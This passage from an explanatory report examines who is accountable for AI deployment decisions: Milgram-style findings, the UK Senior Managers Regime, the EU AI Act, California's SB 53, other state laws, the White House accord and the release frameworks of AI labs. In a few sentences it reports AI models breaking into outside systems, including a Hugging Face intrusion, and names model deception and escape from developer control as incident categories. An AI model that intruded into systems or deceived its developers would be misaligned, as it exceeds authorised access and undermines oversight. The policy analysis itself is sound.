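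In a separate survey, 58% of bank employees in 2016 agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and 66% agreed in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were not rating themselves, but the survey had no comparison group, and the mix of banks changed over the period.

Disciplinary records are harder to interpret. Senior managers held about 7,850 posts, but in about four and a half years firms notified the PRA of only 16 disciplinary cases involving them. The managers may have behaved well, or firms may have been reluctant to report them. Firms also cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the regulator could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts more common.

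The regime seems to have both good and bad effects. Some senior figures interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) said that people made decisions more conscientiously and recorded them more clearly. Others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. A clearer record can help an honest manager explain a decision or a frightened one prepare a defence.

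The regime's staggered introduction allows a better test, because it covered banks from March 2016 but most other financial firms only from December 2019. Researchers could compare how misconduct changed in the two groups between those dates, but nobody seems to have published such a study. For now, the regime provides good evidence that large firms can assign responsibilities to named people, but only weak evidence that this prevents harm.

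In October 2026, UK regulators proposed ending formal certification, a check that employers make on staff below the most senior level, for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The proposal aims to cut costs, so it does not show that certification had failed to improve conduct.

### Seeing the victims, seeing the whole, and stopping the launch

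Companies could also change what people see and what they can do. The evidence for these designs is less direct.

Milgram's participants obeyed less when the learner was in the same room, so bringing affected people closer to a decision may strengthen restraint. For the benefits model, the deployer could read a random sample of flagged claimants' files before setting the threshold. In a sample of 20, about 13 would belong to honest people. Reading the files would convey the 65% figure and also make the claimants more vivid. A simple experiment, which nobody seems to have tried, could separate these two effects by giving some deployers the files and others only the number.

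Letting one person see the whole system mainly addresses missing knowledge, since that person could work out the 65% without help. The experiments with AI teams support this design, but they did not test it on people.

The case for letting several people stop a launch rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose each of three people independently recognises and refuses a harmful model half the time, but wrongly refuses a good model 10% of the time.

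| Who can stop the launch | Harmful models stopped | Good models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer alone | 50% | 10% |
| Any two of the three together | 50% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 27.1% |

Letting any one person stop the launch catches far more harmful models, but also blocks more than a quarter of the good ones. This rule therefore suits decisions where a mistaken launch does much more damage than a delay. Its advantage would shrink if each person relied on the others to object, as people sometimes do when two people must approve a decision (the four-eyes principle).

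A refusal may also need to be visible. Milgram's participants were much more likely to stop after two fellow teachers had refused, so an evaluator's objection might do more good if the designer and the deployer both hear about it.

### Scapegoats

A company that names one person as accountable may just be choosing someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had little control over an automated system's behavior absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers.

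In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a video, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had chosen to switch off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and to rely on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful travel.

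In the benefits case, the caseworker is the most likely scapegoat. A single caseworker who had to review all 4,540 flagged files in a 40-hour week would have about 32 seconds for each. The agency could then claim that a human had checked every case.

The best reply to Elish's objection is to assign responsibility only to people with the knowledge, time and power to carry it out. The deployer would then be answerable for the threshold and the number of caseworkers. The public might still blame the wrong person, as onlookers did in the delegation experiments when they punished powerless intermediaries. But a written record of which decisions each person could make would at least give the caseworker a defence.

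### Will everyone else relax?

Naming one person might also encourage the rest to stop looking. Based on the figures from the beach, this would seldom cancel the benefit. Even if everyone else did nothing, someone would be more likely to act when one person has a 95% chance of acting than when 13 people each have a 20% chance.

Naming one person may work less well in an office. If that person has only a 60% chance of objecting to a harmful launch, five colleagues who each have a 20% chance would do better together, with a 67% chance that at least one objects. It therefore matters more that others stay alert when the named person is in a weaker position.

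There is a hint of this problem in British banking. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers, which found greater caution at the top but less evidence of change among other staff. The survey did not show that those staff had become less careful. The British regime also imposes basic conduct rules on all staff, which is one way to hold a named leader accountable without excusing everyone else.

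### Fear and hidden mistakes

Advocates of blame-free reporting argue that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots to report their own errors. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in the better-led teams, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to mention them.

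Blame could prevent some mistakes and still leave an organisation worse off, because people may report fewer of the mistakes they still make. Suppose evaluators make 100 mistakes a year and report 80 of them, leaving 20 hidden. If a threat of punishment cuts mistakes to 70 but evaluators report only half of them, 35 stay hidden. The manager sees reports fall from 80 to 35 and may think the threat has worked.

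This is a strong argument against punishing people for honest mistakes, but not against holding them accountable for decisions. An agency can protect an evaluator who admits skipping a test and still require the deployer to explain why they launched after a clear warning. The hard cases are those in which the person who made the decision also reports it, such as a deployer who reports that their own threshold was reckless. Complete protection would let that person escape any consequences by confessing, while no protection would encourage them to stay silent.

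### Who should sign for the benefits model?

These findings suggest a procedure for the agency, though much of it goes beyond what anyone has tested:

| Question | Suggested answer | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | The evaluator for the test report, and the deployer for the launch | People who agree to keep watch intervene more often | A promise holds up under pressure from a manager |
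| What do they sign? | A statement of the specific harm they know about | Specific oaths reduce lying about money | Specific statements also reduce harm to other people |
| When? | The evaluator learns before testing who will ask questions, and the deployer signs just before launch | Early notice can improve judgement, and a late oath works slightly better | The same timing works for AI releases |
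| On what information? | The fraud rate, both error rates and a sample of files | People obey less when a victim is in the same room | Reading files has a similar effect |
| Who can stop it? | The designer, the evaluator or the deployer before launch, and a caseworkers' representative afterwards | No direct test | More harmful launches stop, at the cost of more delays |

The wording of the deployer's statement matters most. "I confirm that this model meets the agency's standards" resembles the general oaths, which had little effect. A more specific version would be "About 65 of every 100 people this model flags are honest, and I approve stopping their payments before anyone reads their files."

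A deployer might still have good reasons to sign that sentence, for example if most of the money lost to fraud disappears within days. A deployer who hesitates could instead keep paying people until a caseworker has read their file. Reviewing all 4,540 files at five minutes each would take about 378 hours, or roughly two weeks for a team of five.

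## What do current laws and company rules require of each party?

Current laws and company rules place most duties on organisations and seldom specify which individual must answer for a decision. Some of the most detailed duties have not taken effect, so nobody yet knows whether they will make people more careful.

### The European Union: providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. In the benefits case, the firm that built the model is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An agency that built its own model would be both. The Act has no separate role for an evaluator, who usually works for the provider.

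The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. The provider must manage the system's risks, keep technical records, design it so that a person can oversee and stop it, and tell deployers how accurate it is. Most providers then assess their own compliance, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the EU regime as relying on the manufacturer's own declaration.

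The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it seems dangerous. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. An agency that gave a caseworker 32 seconds per flagged file would struggle to show it had provided that support.

A public body must also assess whom the system could harm, and how, before first using it. The 65% figure depends on the agency's own fraud rate, so it fits naturally in this assessment, although the Act does not specifically require that calculation.

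A deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

An agency that bought a general document-sorting tool and used it to decide who loses benefits would therefore become a provider. Adjusting the benefits model's threshold within a range the provider had planned for probably would not make the agency a provider.

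When a deployer takes over the provider's role, the original provider must normally supply the information the new one needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore limit its involvement with a sentence in the contract, much as some engineers in the interview studies left responsibility to whoever bought their work.

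Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Until the 2027 date, an agency can start using the benefits model without the impact assessment that the AI Act will require, though data protection law still applies.

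The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those makers must tell the firms that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. This helps with one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues identified, in which suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, but not with risks that suppliers are unaware of.

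### California: publish a plan and keep to it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers only developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and review the results when deciding whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release the model.

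The developer must also follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which makes a voluntary procedure legally binding. But the developer still writes the procedure and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The benefits model is far outside the law's scope, however many claimants it harms.

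California's first AI safety law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Late changes narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission of the OpenAI case a mistake.

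### Who can report a danger safely?

SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously. The company must give the employee who reported monthly updates, and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If, for example, a dismissed employee shows that their report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This makes it harder for the company to defend the dismissal with a reason invented afterwards.

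LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that whistleblower protection depends on a person's job and on what they report. SB 53 protects any employee who reports that the company has broken the law, including by ignoring its own framework. When a catastrophic danger breaks no law, it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An evaluator would usually qualify, but a designer might not.

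Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection under SB 53, although companies rely on both to test models. Staff from METR or Apollo Research who work on OpenAI's premises may therefore know about a danger but have less protection than OpenAI's own employees. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process.

An employee can use the anonymous channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. An evaluator who only feels that something is wrong, as the testers of the GPT-4o update did, could make a report and have no claim under this law if the company identified and punished them.

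The state can fine a company $10,000 for retaliating against an employee and up to $1 million for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes and $1 million in less than 18 hours. LawAI thinks the $10,000 fine will deter nobody, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The final act dropped earlier proposals for outside audits and whistleblower protections, according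 to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois has since passed a similar law that requires large developers to get an independent audit, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains. California has so far chosen voluntary audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law under which the state will approve auditors, and a court may consider an audit if someone sues the developer. In September, the governor also asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory checks and emergency shutdowns.

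These state laws may not last. KPMG (2026) warns that a federal executive order could lead to challenges to them. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* listed the proposal as not yet enacted.

The federal government has meanwhile relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them too, and an independent board committee oversees everyone and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

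The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for the controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

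Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the labs' commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no date by which to finish their work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it imposes no legal requirements. Companies that break it would not be fined, but they would risk their reputations and the government's goodwill.

### Who can block a release at the AI companies?

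SB 53 leaves release procedures to the developers, so the companies' own frameworks matter a good deal:

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Subject experts, whose report colleagues criticise | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on "marginal risk" |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive appoints | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
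| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a plan for handling the risk | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Nobody named in the framework |

OpenAI's entry is based on its April 2025 framework, which the company has been revising, and its September 2024 announcement that the board committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Google DeepMind's entry is based on the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it has since revised.

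Whether a named executive or a council approves a release could affect restraint. If Anthropic releases a dangerous model, people will know which two people approved it. A council member can say that the others agreed, as the dean's committee members could. But a council may also include someone whose objection can make it easier for others to refuse, as happened in Milgram's laboratory.

None of the three frameworks gives an individual evaluator a veto.

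### How the rules compare

The table compares the rules on five features that could help people hold back from a harmful release or use. The EU row covers duties for high-risk AI systems, which have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Is a person named? | Is an account due before the decision? | Does that person see the whole system? | Can that person stop it? | Is there a protected way to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
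| EU AI Act | The deployer must name overseers | Yes, from the provider and from public deployers | No, each party sees part | Overseers can interrupt use | Yes, for breaches of the Act |
| SB 53 | No | By the time of release | No, it covers only developers | It gives nobody a veto | Yes, for employees |
| White House accord | No | No | The auditor and the board committee see one company's controls | Not explicitly | None among the commitments |
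| Anthropic | Two executives | Yes, from evaluators | They see the model, but not every use | Yes | Yes, anonymously |
| OpenAI | The chief executive | Yes, from the advisory group | The same | Yes | Yes, if SB 53 applies |
| Google DeepMind | No, councils decide | Yes, in the plan | The same | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if SB 53 applies |

New York's act would be similar to SB 53 here, but without its whistleblower protections. Unlike California's protections, the EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors.

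The clearest weakness is in the fourth column. Anthropic's executives can read a full risk report on a model without knowing that a benefits agency will use the model to stop people's payments. The agency knows about that use, but not how Anthropic trained the model. The EU's information-sharing rules narrow this gap, but they don't give any party all the information.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, most of the explanation required before a release comes from the people who advise on it, while the executives who make the decision explain it to the board afterwards. Expecting to explain a decision can still make executives more careful, but less so if they already know what the board wants to hear.

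### Who pays when several parties contributed?

A claimant who has lost a month's income may care less about release procedures than about who will pay. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe four ways in which the law can give the wrong answer. All four could arise in the benefits case:

- Nobody is liable, because the model learned its mistakes and no person intended them.
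- The wrong person is liable, such as a caseworker who had no time to read the files.
- Several parties are liable, but each escapes by blaming the others.
- Several kinds of law apply, and each party argues for the one that suits it.

Custers and colleagues want to replace these gaps with overlaps. One option is to presume everyone involved is liable unless they prove they had no duty of care. This would help claimants, who cannot find out which supplier made which mistake.

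Custers and colleagues also propose partial duties for people with partial control. An evaluator might have a duty to report a problem but no duty to fix it. The evaluator who reported the 65% clearly would have done enough, while the one who left it out would be liable for the omission. They admit that their approach could discourage innovation, would not close every gap, and would leave courts to work out many details.

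Reed and colleagues, who write about regulation more than compensation, prefer to keep the organisation using the AI primarily responsible. They would add duties for developers and integrators according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Both this proposal and the one by Custers and colleagues match duties to a party's actual role. The main difference is that Custers and colleagues would start by making every party explain why it is not liable, while Reed and colleagues would look first to that organisation.

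How the law divides liability can also affect how careful each party is. Suppose the 2,940 wrongly suspended claimants lose $200 each, or $588,000 in total, and a $250,000 test would have prevented the loss. A party that expects to pay the whole loss will buy the test. If three parties each expect to pay a third, the test saves each of them only $196,000, which is less than it costs, so none will buy it alone. Dividing liability can therefore weaken care even among people who feel fully responsible, much as witnesses in the volunteer's dilemma wait for each other to act.

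Making all three liable for everything could instead lead to too much testing. If each bought its own test, they would spend $750,000 to prevent a loss of $588,000. A better rule would require one party to test, probably the one that can do it most cheaply, and make that party pay the full loss if it fails to. This supports allocating duties by knowledge and control, provided that the law does so before the harm occurs and not only in court afterwards.

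The EU already uses overlapping liability for some harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not missed payments, so most of the benefits claimants would need to rely on other laws.

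Money is also only one remedy. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish compensation from stopping a harm, correcting it, and preventing it. The agency can stop the suspensions today, but perhaps only the firm that built the model can retrain it. A court that made one of them pay all the compensation would not necessarily both stop the suspensions and get the model retrained.

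Liability usually falls on the employer, not the individual employee. This risk can make a company order more tests, but an engineer who knows the company will pay has no new personal reason to object. Britain's Senior Managers Regime is unusual because it makes named individuals answer to a regulator.

### Do these rules change what people do?

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these AI rules has changed how people behave. The EU's duties for high-risk AI and New York's law have not taken effect, and the first deadlines in the White House accord have not arrived.

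SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. Starting January 1, 2027, California must publish summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. These will be hard to interpret, since a rise in reports could mean that employees feel safer reporting or that models have become more dangerous.

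Companies have recently disclosed several cases of models breaking into outside systems. Mascellino counts four at Anthropic, as well as incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The law did not cover the best-known case, so these disclosures do not show that it works. Neither does OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, since the company said it was applying its own standards.

Comparing states will not settle the question either. Illinois requires audits and California does not, but the same few companies operate in both. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would leave no unaudited group for comparison.

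Whistleblower protection may be easier to study. LawAI notes that SB 53 protects only people whose employment falls under California law. A researcher could ask evaluators at one company whether they had raised concerns before and after January 2026, then compare those in California with those in places where the law did not change. If reports rose only in California, the new protection would be a likely reason. The survey would still rely on people's own accounts and need enough evaluators willing to answer.
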